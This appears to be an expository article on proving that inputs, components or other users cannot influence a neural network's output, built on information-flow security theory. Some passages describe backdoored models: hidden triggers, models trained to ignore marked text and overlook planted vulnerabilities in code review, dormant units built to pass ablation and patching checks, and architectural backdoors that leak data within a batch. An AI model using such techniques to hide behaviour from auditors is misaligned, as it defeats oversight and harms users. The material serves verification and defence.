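# Proving that a component, input or side channel cannot influence a neural network's output

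## What it means for one part of a network to have no influence on the output

In computer security, a system has the property of noninterference if two runs that differ only in one named source, such as a confidential file, give the same observed output. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982 for computers that several people share, and later researchers built tools that prove it for ordinary programs. The same property matters for neural networks. A lender may have to show that its model makes no use of an applicant's ethnicity. A company that serves many customers from one language model wants to be sure that one customer's text cannot alter another's answer. The buyer of a model from an unknown supplier wants to rule out a hidden trigger that switches its behaviour.

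A neural network gets its behavior from a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the training examples. In most designs, nearly every input has some path to nearly every output. A claim of no influence has to hold despite those paths, so its exact wording matters.

### How a network computes its output

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph whose nodes each perform an operation on real numbers. Most nodes compute either a weighted sum or an activation function. A weighted sum multiplies each incoming number by a constant (a weight), adds up the products and adds one more constant (the bias). The activation function is very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, a very small network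 might compute max(0, 2x + 1). At x = 1 the output is 3, but for every x below −0.5 the weighted sum is negative and the output is 0. Within that range x has no influence on the output, even though its weight is 2.

Engineers usually arrange the nodes in layers, with each layer taking its inputs from the one before. A node's activation is its value on a given input. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, often converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Every score enters that sum, so a source that changes a single score changes all the probabilities.

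Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their parts. The text is first split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and an embedding table maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small stack of weighted sums and activation functions. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Finally, an unembedding step turns the total into scores, or logits, one for each token that could come next.

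Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position, an attention head computes how much weight to give that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their information to the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time, so a word can affect the computation at another position only through attention. Within a position there is much less separation. The residual stream is a sum, so whatever a component adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the output of any component can influence any component downstream. A component here is any part that a researcher picks out for study, such as a neuron, an attention head, a filter in an image network or a direction in activation space.

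### The definition by two runs

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, carries the security definition over to networks. Take a network N and divide its inputs into public ones, P, and secret ones. N has noninterference if

for all x and x′: x_P = x′_P implies N(x) = N(x′).

The secret part of the input has no influence on the output if any two inputs with the same public part produce the same output. "Public" and "secret" are security terms, but the secret part here is whatever source the claim rules out as an influence, whether or not it is confidential.

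An input can be connected to the output and still have no influence on it, because influence is defined by the function the network computes. In N(p, s) = p + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s, the input s enters three times with a nonzero weight, but the three terms always cancel (at s = 3 they are 3 − 0 − 3, and at s = −2 they are 0 − 2 + 2). The output is always p, so s has no influence. In N(p, s) = p + ReLU(s − 2), runs with the same p give equal outputs at s = 0 and s = 1 but a different output at s = 3, which disproves noninterference. When the inputs are real numbers, finitely many equal pairs of runs can't prove noninterference, so a proof has to cover all pairs at once.

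For ordinary programs, the definition must also deal with runs that never end. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) uses a version that covers only pairs of executions that both halt. It requires that if the starting states look alike to an observer of public data, the final states must look alike too. A single pass through a network always ends, so the restriction is mostly unnecessary. Chatbots are a partial exception because they generate tokens until a stop token comes up, which makes the length of the answer part of the output. They also usually draw each token at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ by chance, and a comparison has to use the scores or hold the random draws fixed.

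Approximate noninterference allows the outputs to differ by at most a stated amount δ whenever two inputs agree on the public part, instead of requiring them to be equal. Wurm argues that exact equality is the wrong test for a trained model because the network will fail it, typically by a margin far too small to matter, if the secret correlates with anything in the training data. Wurm offers this as a practical judgement, without measurements, but it is consistent with the fact that ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly 0.

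A small δ limits the size of an effect but not how much an observer can learn from it. Take N(p, s) = p + 0.001s, where s is 0 or 1. Changing s moves the output by only 0.001, which would be acceptable for most fairness purposes. Yet if p has only two decimals, an observer can read s from the third decimal of the output. Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi (2018), in *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels*, faced a related problem with the running times of programs, where measurement noise makes it impractical to require exact equality. In one of their examples, two secrets produce times within 3 milliseconds of each other at every public input. An eavesdropper who collects times for many inputs can still reliably tell the secrets apart, because the two curves of time against input have different shapes. They therefore choose a distance measure that suits the kind of noise, for instance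 by adding up the differences across all inputs.

Wurm proposes a version with tolerance δ that compares two populations of inputs, which is weaker than comparing pairs of runs. It requires every output that either population can produce to lie within δ of some output that the other can produce. Suppose p ranges from 0 to 1, and the output is p when s = 0 and 1 − p when s = 1. The populations with s = 0 and s = 1 both produce exactly the numbers from 0 to 1, so they pass even with δ = 0. But for an applicant with p = 0.9, changing s from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so someone worried about how the model treats that applicant needs to compare pairs of runs.

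### Naming the source, the observed output and the domain

The claim "X has no influence" can be checked only if it specifies a source, an observed output and a domain of inputs. Changing any of these can make a true claim false.

The source may be a field of the input, such as age or postcode, a stretch of text inside a prompt, or a component inside the network. It may also be something outside the mathematical description of the model, such as another user's request in the same batch or the order in which a chip adds up rounded numbers. N(x) has no argument for these, so a claim about them has to concern the running system. Timing can be a source, because the moment a request arrives can decide which other requests share its batch. It can also be part of the observable output, because an outsider can measure how long an answer takes.

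Wurm defines noninterference over all the output numbers but counterfactual fairness over the predicted class alone. If changing the protected attribute moves a pair of scores from (3.0, 1.0) to (2.6, 1.4), the predicted class stays the same but its probability falls from 88 to 77 percent. This doesn't affect the decision of a lender that only approves or rejects, but it costs the applicant money if the lender sets interest rates by the probability. If the observer can also measure response time, equal outputs are not enough to show that the secret has no influence. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues examined the Java package that matches text against patterns, treating the pattern as the secret. Response times separated 1,154 secret patterns into 162 distinguishable groups, and the OpenJDK security team confirmed the leak.

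The domain may be every possible input, a region, or a list of examples. Wurm's exact definition covers all real vectors, including inputs nobody would supply, whereas the fairness version applies only within a stated region. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, mostly use lists. For example, Li and Subramani set chosen components to 0 and check on 200 held-out examples per task whether the most probable token is still the right answer. Such a result covers only those examples and that token.

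Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, specifies every part of such a claim. The source is the content of a marked span of text, and the observed output is every activation at positions outside the span. The claim covers any replacement content that keeps the span's position and its length in tokens. It assumes that the span's routes to other positions are closed, that execution is deterministic, and that a result does not depend on which other requests share the batch. The length is fixed because length can itself reveal content, and Russinovich advises padding spans to standard lengths where that matters. In substitution tests on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, the activations outside the span remained identical to the last bit.

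The same scheme covers hidden triggers, which Wurm defines as patches of input values that force a chosen class whatever the rest of the input contains. If the patched coordinates have no influence on the predicted class, they cannot contain such a trigger unless the network assigns that class to every input in the domain. An attacker can also exploit a lack of influence. Russinovich trained models to behave as if any text between two special markers did not exist, and one variant overlooked planted vulnerabilities during code review.

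### Three claims about a component

When the source is a component, "no influence" has at least three meanings. We can write the network as f(x) = g(x, h(x)) for x in the domain D, where h(x) is the component's activation and g is the rest of the network, which takes that activation as its second argument.

- (a) Setting the component to a constant c changes no output: g(x, c) = g(x, h(x)) for every x in D.
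- (b) Setting it to its value on any other input changes no output: g(x, h(x′)) = g(x, h(x)) for every x and x′ in D.
- (c) Setting it to any value at all changes no output: g(x, v) = g(x, h(x)) for every x in D and every number v.

Researchers call the replacement in (a) ablation and the one in (b) patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", claim (b) is false for that activation. If the output does not move, the activation may still carry the relevant information, although *PatchLens* concludes that the information was encoded elsewhere. For example, two components may hold the same number, and the output may depend only on the larger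 of their two values. Patching a smaller number into one component then leaves the output unchanged, even though that component carried all the information.

Claim (c) is the two-run definition applied to g, with the slot as the secret input, and it implies both (a) and (b). Claim (b) implies (a) only if the constant is a value that the component takes somewhere in D. The average is often used as the constant, but it may not be such a value. For example, a component that is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half has an average of 0.5 but never takes that value.

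Two small networks show how the claims come apart. In both, x lies between 0 and 1.

In the first, h = x and y = ReLU(h − x). In normal operation h − x is 0, so y is 0. Ablating h to 0 gives y = ReLU(−x), which is still 0 everywhere, so (a) holds. Patching h = 1 from the run on x = 1 into the run on x = 0.2 gives y = ReLU(1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so (b) fails. Ablating h to its average of 0.5 would also have revealed the effect, since it gives y = 0.3 at x = 0.2. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that experimenters often leave implicit.

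This works because x reaches the output both through h and directly. If the component and the rest of the network took separate inputs that varied independently, (a) would imply (b), because an output that always equals what the constant gives is the same for every value h can take. In a transformer, the two routes nearly always share inputs because the residual stream bypasses every component.

In the second network, h = ReLU(x − 2) and y = x + h. Since x never exceeds 1, h is always 0. Ablating h to 0 or patching in its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so claims (a) and (b) hold. Claim (c) fails because setting h to 5 changes y to x + 5. Claims (a) and (b) hold only because the domain is restricted. If x may go up to 3, then h = 1 at x = 3, ablating it there lowers y from 4 to 3, and (a) and (b) fail too.

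*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes building this second situation into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In one version, Liu and Chen added ReLU units with a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces. The units stay at 0 on all those prompts, so ablating them to 0 or patching them between prompts has no effect on the output. But an intervention elsewhere in the model can push the units past their threshold. Liu and Chen calibrated each unit so that an overshoot of one standard deviation changes the difference between two answers' scores by about 3.

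The gap between (a) and (b) also appears in networks that nobody has tampered with. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define tolerant versions of (a) and (b) for the components outside a circuit. They selected circuits in image networks by setting the other components to 0 or to their average, then tested the circuits against all the values those components can reach over a region of inputs. Across four datasets, only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits passed.

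Redundancy can produce the same gap, as Khemais (2026) shows in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. In the smallest example, a score is the sum of two activations and the decision is the score's sign. On input A both activations are 1 and the score is 2. On input B both are −½ and the score is −1. Setting either activation to 0 changes the score on both inputs but neither decision. Patching one activation from A into B raises B's score to ½ and flips the decision. Khemais proves that, in additive models of this kind, patching measures the difference between a component's values on two inputs, ablation measures its value on one, and neither bounds the other.

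One can object that patching tests states that never occur. In the first small network, h always equals x, so h = 1 with x = 0.2 occurs only because of the patch. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how common such states are. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. If we take the first activation from a run at (r, 0) and the second from a run at (0, r), the patched pair (r, r) lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle, although each value occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless when later layers do not respond to them and pernicious when they activate pathways that natural inputs do not. They add that the harm depends on the claim being made.

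For noninterference, the right choice among the three claims seems to depend on what the proof is for. Someone who wants to delete a component from a model and keep its behaviour on D needs only (a) for the constant that replaces the component. Someone who asserts that the component's varying values make no difference to the rest of the computation needs (b). For that purpose, the failure in the first small network matters, because y stays at 0 only as long as h and x match, and a later change to the weights that produce h could end that match. Claim (c) is appropriate when the component may take values that D does not produce, through unexpected inputs, memory faults or retraining of earlier layers. It is the hardest of the three to satisfy, but its proof can leave out the part of the network that computes h.

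## How computer security proves the absence of information flow

File permissions control which programs may open a confidential file, but not what a permitted program does with the contents. The program could copy some or all of them into a public file. In the 1970s, security researchers began to design rules for tracking information as a program moves and combines it. Their work led to methods for proving noninterference for whole programs and, in 2013, for the core of an operating system.

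### Labels and lattices

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every file, variable and user a label and specifies which labels may flow to which. A ≤ B means that information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. The simplest system has only the labels L (low, or public) and H (high, or secret), with L ≤ H, so public data may move into a secret file but secret data may not move into a public one. In a richer system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, a label is any combination of these three categories. Data may move only to places whose label includes every category in the data's own label. A diagnosis labelled {medical} may go into a file labelled {medical, financial}, but nothing from that file may go into one labelled {medical}.

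When an operation combines several values, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as high as each of theirs, called their join. Denning derives this rule from consistency. If a system allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, a program could set b to 0, run the permitted statement and end up with a in c. The sum therefore needs a label at least as high as a's and b's. It doesn't need one higher than their join, because a program could move a and b separately into variables with that label and add them there. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest label for constants forms a lattice. Because the order is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, so a checker can examine them one by one.

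Some flows are hard to see because no statement copies the secret. For example, suppose a program contains the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where a is secret and b starts at 1. If a is 5, the assignment never runs, but anyone who sees that b is still 1 learns that a is not 0. Denning calls this an implicit flow. An explicit flow transfers a value directly, as in b := a.

A system that updates labels while the program runs can miss an implicit flow. Suppose b starts at 1 with the public label L, and the program runs b := 0 only if a, which has the secret label H, is 0. When a is 0, the system runs the assignment and can raise b's label to H. When a is 5, the assignment doesn't run, so b is still 1 and still labeled L, and the public may read it. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which Denning describes, avoids this leak by fixing each variable's label in advance. It also keeps a label for the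 program's current position, which it joins with the condition's label on entering a branch, and it blocks assignments to any variable whose label is too low. With b fixed at L, the machine blocks b := 0 when a is 0, so b stays at 1 whatever a is. Fenton proved that when labels are fixed, it is enough to check the assignments the program reaches.

The same machinery covers integrity, which means protecting important data from improper influence, whereas confidentiality stops protected data from influencing what outsiders see. For integrity, the labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ≤ U, so untrusted data may not reach a trusted place. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, handle both properties with one set of rules, in which U takes the place of H. A hidden trigger in a model is an integrity failure. If one customer's text alters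 another customer's answer from a shared language model, the second customer has lost integrity and the first may have lost confidentiality.

### Deleting one user's commands

A lattice specifies which flows a system should permit, but we also need to define what it means for a running system to comply. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, model a shared computer as a machine with a set of states. Each command from a user moves the machine to a new state, and an output function determines what each user sees in that state. A history w is a list of pairs, each consisting of a user and a command. For a group of users G, let w∖G be the history that remains after we delete every pair whose user is in G. The group does not interfere with user u if

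view(u, w) = view(u, w∖G) for every history w.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a printer that numbers its jobs. Ann prints a page, and then Bob prints one and sees that it is job 2. If we delete Ann's command, Bob sees job 1. Ann therefore interferes with Bob, even though Bob never sees Ann's page.

This agrees with the two-run definition. If two histories differ only in G's commands, deleting those commands from each leaves the same shorter history, and u must have the same view of all three.

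Goguen and Meseguer also apply the definition to a set of commands instead of a group of users. For example, if all the commands that create, change or delete a file F don't interfere with user u, and F did not exist at the start, the machine must always report to u that F does not exist, whatever other users have done. A security policy is a list of such requirements, separate from the machine that has to meet them. Goguen and Meseguer stress that only the final step, proving that a model of the machine meets the policy, is purely mathematical. People still have to decide what the policy should be and whether the model fits the real system.

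### Typing rules and what they guarantee

Nobody can try every history or every pair of runs, so an information-flow type system checks the program's text instead. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) described checks simple enough to include in most compilers. Volpano and colleagues rewrote such checks as typing rules and proved that any program that passes them satisfies noninterference.

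In their system, every variable has a fixed label. These are the main rules, where τ stands for any label:

- An expression has label τ if every variable in it has label τ or lower. A constant may take any label.
- If the variable x and the expression e both have label τ, then the assignment x := e is a command of type τ.
- If the condition e has label τ and the commands c and c′ both have type τ, then "if e then c else c′" is a command of type τ.

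A command has type τ only if every variable it assigns to is labelled τ or higher. Expressions and commands can therefore change level in opposite directions. An expression labelled L may count as H, because treating public data as secret does no harm. A command of type H may count as type L, because it writes only to H variables and so also meets the weaker requirement for type L. Loops follow the same rule as branches, and a sequence of commands has type τ if each command in it does.

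The next program, adapted from *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* (Smith, 2007), copies the last bit of a secret h into a public variable l, although neither assignment mentions h.

```
if h mod 2 = 0 then
    l := 0
else
    l := 1
```

The condition contains h, so its label is H, and no rule can lower it. The branching rule then requires both branches to have type H. In the second line, the constant 0 may take any label, but l has the fixed label L, so the assignment has type L. A command of type L can't count as type H, so the checker rejects the program. If l were secret too, both assignments would have type H and the program would pass.

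Arrays can hide a similar flow. In another of Smith's examples, a program starts with an array of zeros, writes a 1 at position h, then searches for the 1 and stores its position in l. The program writes only a constant into the array, but its position reveals the secret. A type system that covers arrays has to treat a write at a secret position as a write of secret data.

Suppose two runs of a program that passes the check start from memories that agree on every variable labelled τ or lower. By the soundness theorem, if both runs end, their final memories also agree on those variables. With τ = L, this means that changing the secrets can't change any public result.

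Volpano and colleagues prove this by considering two cases at each branch or loop. If the condition has label τ or lower, both runs compute the same value for it and take the same path. Otherwise they may take different paths, but the branching rule stops either path from writing to a variable labelled τ or lower, so the runs still agree on those variables when the paths rejoin.

Some earlier soundness proofs used a machine that labels every value as the program runs, and showed that the checks on the program's text agree with those labels. Volpano and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the labels are correct. Their theorem compares the final values of variables in an ordinary run, without labels, so it doesn't assume that the labelling rules are correct. The question of whether the labels are correct also arises for any system that labels the values inside a neural network.

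The theorem covers only pairs of runs that both end. The loop "while h = 1 do h := 1" passes the check because it writes only to h. But it runs forever if h starts at 1 and stops at once otherwise, so anyone who can tell whether it has ended learns whether h was 1. The theorem also assumes a deterministic language. If a program may assign a random number to l, two runs from the same memory can end with different values of l even though no secret is involved. The original language was very small, but Volpano and Smith's *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security* gives a similar guarantee for a language with procedures.

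The rules also reject some programs that leak nothing. The assignment l := h − h always sets l to 0, but the checker rejects it because h − h inherits the label H from h. The rules use only the labels of variables and do not account for the two terms cancelling. For the same reason, they would reject the network p + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s, which always outputs p, if s were secret and the output public. They also reject "l := h; l := 0" because the first assignment fails the check, even though the second erases the secret.

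A sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some harmless programs. Adding l := h to the end of any program q that does not mention h or l creates a program that leaks h if q ends. If q runs forever, there are no final memories to compare, so the combined program satisfies the definition. A checker that got every case right would therefore decide whether any given program ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This particular obstacle does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations.

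### Turning two runs into one

To accept l := h − h, a method has to reason about the values that different runs produce. Most verification tools check claims about one run at a time, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". Such a claim divides all possible runs into allowed and forbidden ones, and a program satisfies it if all its runs are allowed.

Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) why noninterference cannot be checked by testing each run separately. For example, suppose that three programs read a secret bit h. The first always outputs 0, the second always outputs 1, and the third outputs h. The first two satisfy noninterference, so a test of single runs would have to accept all their runs, including "h is 0 and the output is 0" and "h is 1 and the output is 1". Those are the third program's only two runs, so the test would also accept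 that program, even though it reveals h.

Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. Noninterference is one, and so is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A k-safety hyperproperty is one whose violation can always be demonstrated with at most k runs. For deterministic programs, noninterference has k = 2, because a single pair of runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs disproves it. A safety property is one whose violation shows up within a finite part of a single run. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to checking a safety property of k copies of that system running side by side.

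Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, had already used two copies in this way. Their method makes a second copy of the program, renames all its variables and places it after the first. It then asks for a proof that if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever values h and h′ have. For l := h − h, the combined program is

l := h − h; l′ := h′ − h′

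Both l and l′ end at 0, so the claim holds and the method accepts the program. In the four-line program above, h = 0 gives l = 0 and h′ = 1 gives l′ = 1, so a verifier that finds these values has found two secrets that an observer can tell apart. An error from the typing rules is less informative because it may be a false alarm.

Barthe and colleagues' method, self-composition, is sound and complete, whereas typing is only sound. Completeness here means that the claim about the combined program is true whenever the original program has noninterference, but a verifier may not be able to find the proof. The method often leads to questions that no algorithm can decide in general, and it is not obvious how to build the proof for a large program from proofs about its parts.

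Typing also takes less work than self-composition. It needs only a few label comparisons for each statement, and a tool can infer many of the labels. Self-composition requires reasoning about what the program computes. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a public n in a loop and stores the total in l. Typing accepts it immediately because every variable is public. If one copy of the program runs after the other, a verifier has to derive the value of l at the end of the first loop, for instance by showing that it equals n(n + 1)/2. If the two copies run in step, the verifier only has to show that their totals, l and l′, are equal after each round. Clarkson and Schneider note that Barthe and colleagues' method also allows copies that run in parallel.

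Branches can make the problem much larger. A program with 20 independent branches in a row has up to 2²⁰ paths (about a million), so two copies have up to 2⁴⁰ pairs of paths (about a trillion). Solvers can often handle many of these pairs together, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of branches.

### Permitted leaks and how to measure them

Many useful programs have to reveal something about a secret. A login page that rejects a guess reveals that the guess is not the password. A hospital may want to publish the average age of its patients while keeping each patient's age secret. Strict noninterference rules out both. Practical systems therefore need declassification, an explicit exception that lets some labelled information through.

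A simple approach is to add a command that changes a label from H to L, but this makes the type system's remaining guarantees hard to state. Volpano and colleagues discuss the integrity version, an operator that turns an untrusted value into a trusted one. Their soundness theorem no longer holds when the language includes that operator.

We can recover a precise guarantee by stating which function of the secrets the program may reveal. Let d(x) be that function. The requirement becomes

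for all x and x′: if x_P = x′_P and d(x) = d(x′), then the public outputs are equal.

Suppose a program is allowed to publish the average of two secret salaries, h₁ and h₂. It first runs h₂ := h₁ and then publishes the average, which now equals the first person's salary. A checker that only looks for an approved averaging command would accept this program. The program violates the definition, because salaries of (30, 50) and (50, 30) have the same average of 40 but lead to outputs of 30 and 50.

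A policy can also restrict which part of a system may release information. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt "trusted" subsystems from the security policy altogether, and they wanted a precise statement of what each one may do. Their definition does not assume that permitted influence is transitive, so a policy can let a secret file influence a release program, and let that program influence a public page, while forbidding the file to influence the page directly. Security researchers call this kind of requirement intransitive noninterference.

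When a program has to reveal something about a secret, quantitative information flow measures how much. It defines the leak as the observer's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) describes this approach and computes such leaks for real programs.

For example, suppose a secret is an 8-bit number and all 256 values are equally likely. The observer starts with log₂ 256 = 8 bits of uncertainty. The program outputs the remainder after division by 4. Each of the four possible remainders fits exactly 64 secrets, so log₂ 64 = 6 bits of uncertainty remain and the program has leaked 8 − 6 = 2 bits. A deterministic program can leak at most log₂ of the number of possible outputs, so 2 bits is the maximum for four outputs. A program with only one possible output for each public input leaks log₂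 1 = 0 bits, which is noninterference.

The size of a leak can depend on how we measure uncertainty. Suppose the 8-bit secret is a password, and an attacker may make one guess and learn whether it is right. Measured with Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, the leak is only about 0.04 bits, because the program nearly always rejects the guess and leaves 255 candidates. Min-entropy instead uses the attacker's chance of naming the secret in one try. That chance is 1/256 before the program replies and 2/256 on average afterward, because the attacker knows the password if the guess was right and otherwise picks from 255 candidates. The chance doubles, so the leak is 1 bit. If the attacker can keep guessing, the program eventually reveals all 8 bits.

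Proving a limit on a leak is harder than proving that there is none. To refute the claim that a program has at most four possible outputs, we need five runs that all give different outputs, so a proof by self-composition needs five copies of the program. In general, a limit of N outputs needs N + 1 copies. Phan reports that this made an earlier analysis of programs from the Linux kernel very slow, and cites a proof by Yasuoka and Terauchi that no fixed number of runs is enough for the general problem. Phan's method instead counts the possible outputs with a logical solver, which cut the analysis of those programs from hours to seconds.

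### The proof for the seL4 kernel

These ideas also work for seL4, a microkernel in practical use. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues described in *seL4* a computer-checked proof that the kernel enforces noninterference between separate partitions of a machine. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. A partition can contain a complete copy of Linux with its applications, and the proof assumes that all these programs are hostile and can cooperate. They may know the code and configuration of the whole system, but not the contents of other partitions.

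The theorem compares two runs from different starting states. For a partition p and a number of steps n, the policy determines which partitions may influence p within those steps, directly or through others. If the two starting states have the same scheduler state and the same contents in all these partitions, then p has the same contents in both runs after n steps. This property, a form of intransitive noninterference, hides what other partitions contain but not when they run, because every partition may know the fixed schedule.

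Murray and colleagues reduced this claim about many steps to an equivalent condition on a single step. If the running partition may send information to partition p, they had to show that p's new contents depend only on p, the running partition and the scheduler. If the running partition may not send information to p, an earlier proof about seL4 shows that the step leaves p unchanged. Volpano and colleagues' proof has a similar structure. It shows that two runs either take the same path or can't write to anything an observer sees.

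To save work, the team first proved the property for an abstract specification of the kernel and then carried it over to the C code. This step needs care because a more detailed version of a system can lose a security property. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a specification lets a program output 0, 1 or a secret bit. An observer can't infer the secret from the set of possible outputs, but a program that always outputs the secret also meets the specification. Murray and colleagues avoided the problem with a stricter property, which does not allow the specification to leave open any choice that user programs can see. Removing such choices from the specification took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. Another 26 went into the information-flow proofs, and the rest into a new scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slots. The work relied on an earlier proof that the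 C code implements the specification, which had taken about 25 person-years.

The work uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. A program in seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, a protected token that grants access. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A partition that gives up its own capability can therefore learn from the effect whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, where no partition can reach it. They also had to disable all interrupts except the timer's, so programs that control devices have to check repeatedly for new data.

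The 2013 information-flow proof also assumes that the compiler, about 450 lines of assembly code, the startup code and the hardware work correctly. Murray and Sewell (2013) removed the need to trust the compiler by combining this proof with another showing that the kernel's machine code matches its C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues include both proofs in their overview of the seL4 verification. The information-flow proof also assumes that devices can't read or write memory without going through the processor. Graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, normally do access memory this way, so a system that used one would need further arguments.

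The theorem does not cover timing. Its model represents time only roughly, through timer interrupts that every partition may observe. On real hardware, one partition can change which data is in a shared cache, the small fast memory close to the processor, and another can detect the change by timing its own reads. A partition can also make a system call just before its time slot ends and delay the start of the next slot. Murray and colleagues confirm that both channels existed in seL4. A system can clear or divide the cache and refuse calls near the end of a slot, but these measures can slow the system. Murray and colleagues argue that ruling out all timing channels is impossible on modern commodity hardware, and that designers should instead limit how much information these channels can carry.

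## Tracking labels through tensors and through calls to a language model

A neural network is a program with a fixed list of steps and hardly any branches, so the label rules for ordinary programs are easy to apply to it. How much the rules can prove depends on what is labeled. Researchers have labeled the individual numbers inside a network, and whole pieces of text that enter and leave a language model.

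### Label rules for tensor operations

Networks keep their numbers in tensors, which are arrays with one or more dimensions. A vector is a tensor with one dimension and a matrix is a tensor with two. To track influence, we can give each number x a label L(x), the set of sources that may have influenced it. The join of two labels is then the union of the two sets. Trained weights are the same for every input, so their label is the empty set. Four rules cover much of an ordinary network:

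- Addition, cᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ: L(cᵢ) = L(aᵢ) ∪ L(bᵢ).
- ReLU, cᵢ = max(0, aᵢ): L(cᵢ) = L(aᵢ).
- Matrix multiplication, C = AB: the entry cᵢⱼ is the sum of aᵢₖbₖⱼ over all k, so L(cᵢⱼ) is the union of all the labels in row i of A and column j of B.
- Reshaping, which arranges the same numbers in a tensor of a different shape: every number keeps its label.

Suppose a lender's model takes age, income and postcode as inputs. A dense layer, which connects every input to every output, computes

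yⱼ = w₁ⱼ · age + w₂ⱼ · income + w₃ⱼ · postcode + bⱼ

so every yⱼ gets the label {age, income, postcode}. All later layers combine numbers that already have the full label. After one dense layer, label tracking can therefore no longer show that the decision is independent of the postcode. This is true even if every postcode weight is 0, because the rule for matrix multiplication doesn't look at the values of the weights. A rule that skipped zero weights would still be sound for finite inputs, but it would seldom help, since ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly 0.

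The same rules work much better for keeping users apart. A server usually processes several requests together as a batch, which makes better use of the hardware. If Ann's request is the first row of a matrix X and Bob's is the second, a dense layer multiplies X by the weights W, and the labels look like this:

```
    X            W            XW
Ann   Ann      -   -      Ann   Ann
Bob   Bob      -   -      Bob   Bob
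```

Each entry in the first row of XW uses only the first row of X and a column of weights, so its label is {Ann}. Attention combines positions within one request, so it also keeps the requests separate. They stay separate through any number of such layers and for every choice of weights, so retraining can't change this. Their labels mix only when an operation combines requests, such as an average over the whole batch.

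### The Batch Isolation Checker

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes the Batch Isolation Checker, a tool that applies such rules to real models. It reads models in ONNX, a standard file format that stores a model as a graph of operators and the tensors that pass between them. The tool is meant to detect whether a supplier has edited this graph so that one user's data reaches another user's answer. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, has more than 4,000 operators, so a person reviewing its graph could easily miss a few extra ones.

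The checker pairs every tensor with a shadow tensor of the same shape that holds the labels. It labels every number in request i with i and gives the weights a neutral label. It then applies a label rule for each operator in the graph and compares the output labels with the expected ones. If answer i depends on no other request than request i, the model has noninterference between the users in a batch.

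Storing complete sets of labels would take too much memory. A batch of 64 requests has 2⁶⁴ possible sets, and the tensors can contain many millions of numbers. Küchler and colleagues therefore store only the smallest and the largest label in each set. To combine two numbers, the checker takes the smaller of their minimums and the larger of their maximums:

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

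The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other pair unchanged.

Suppose a number depends on requests 2 and 5, so its pair is (2, 5). If the model adds a number that depends on request 3, the pair is still (2, 5) and doesn't record whether request 3 is involved. The pair still always gives the same verdict as the full set, because the checker only has to decide whether i is the sole label in answer i, and a set contains only i exactly when its smallest and largest members are both i. Combining pairs can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so a number that has picked up a second label can't later appear to have only one. The checker must still compare the label with the expected one, because if an operator swapped Ann's row with Bob's, every number would have a single label, but the wrong one.

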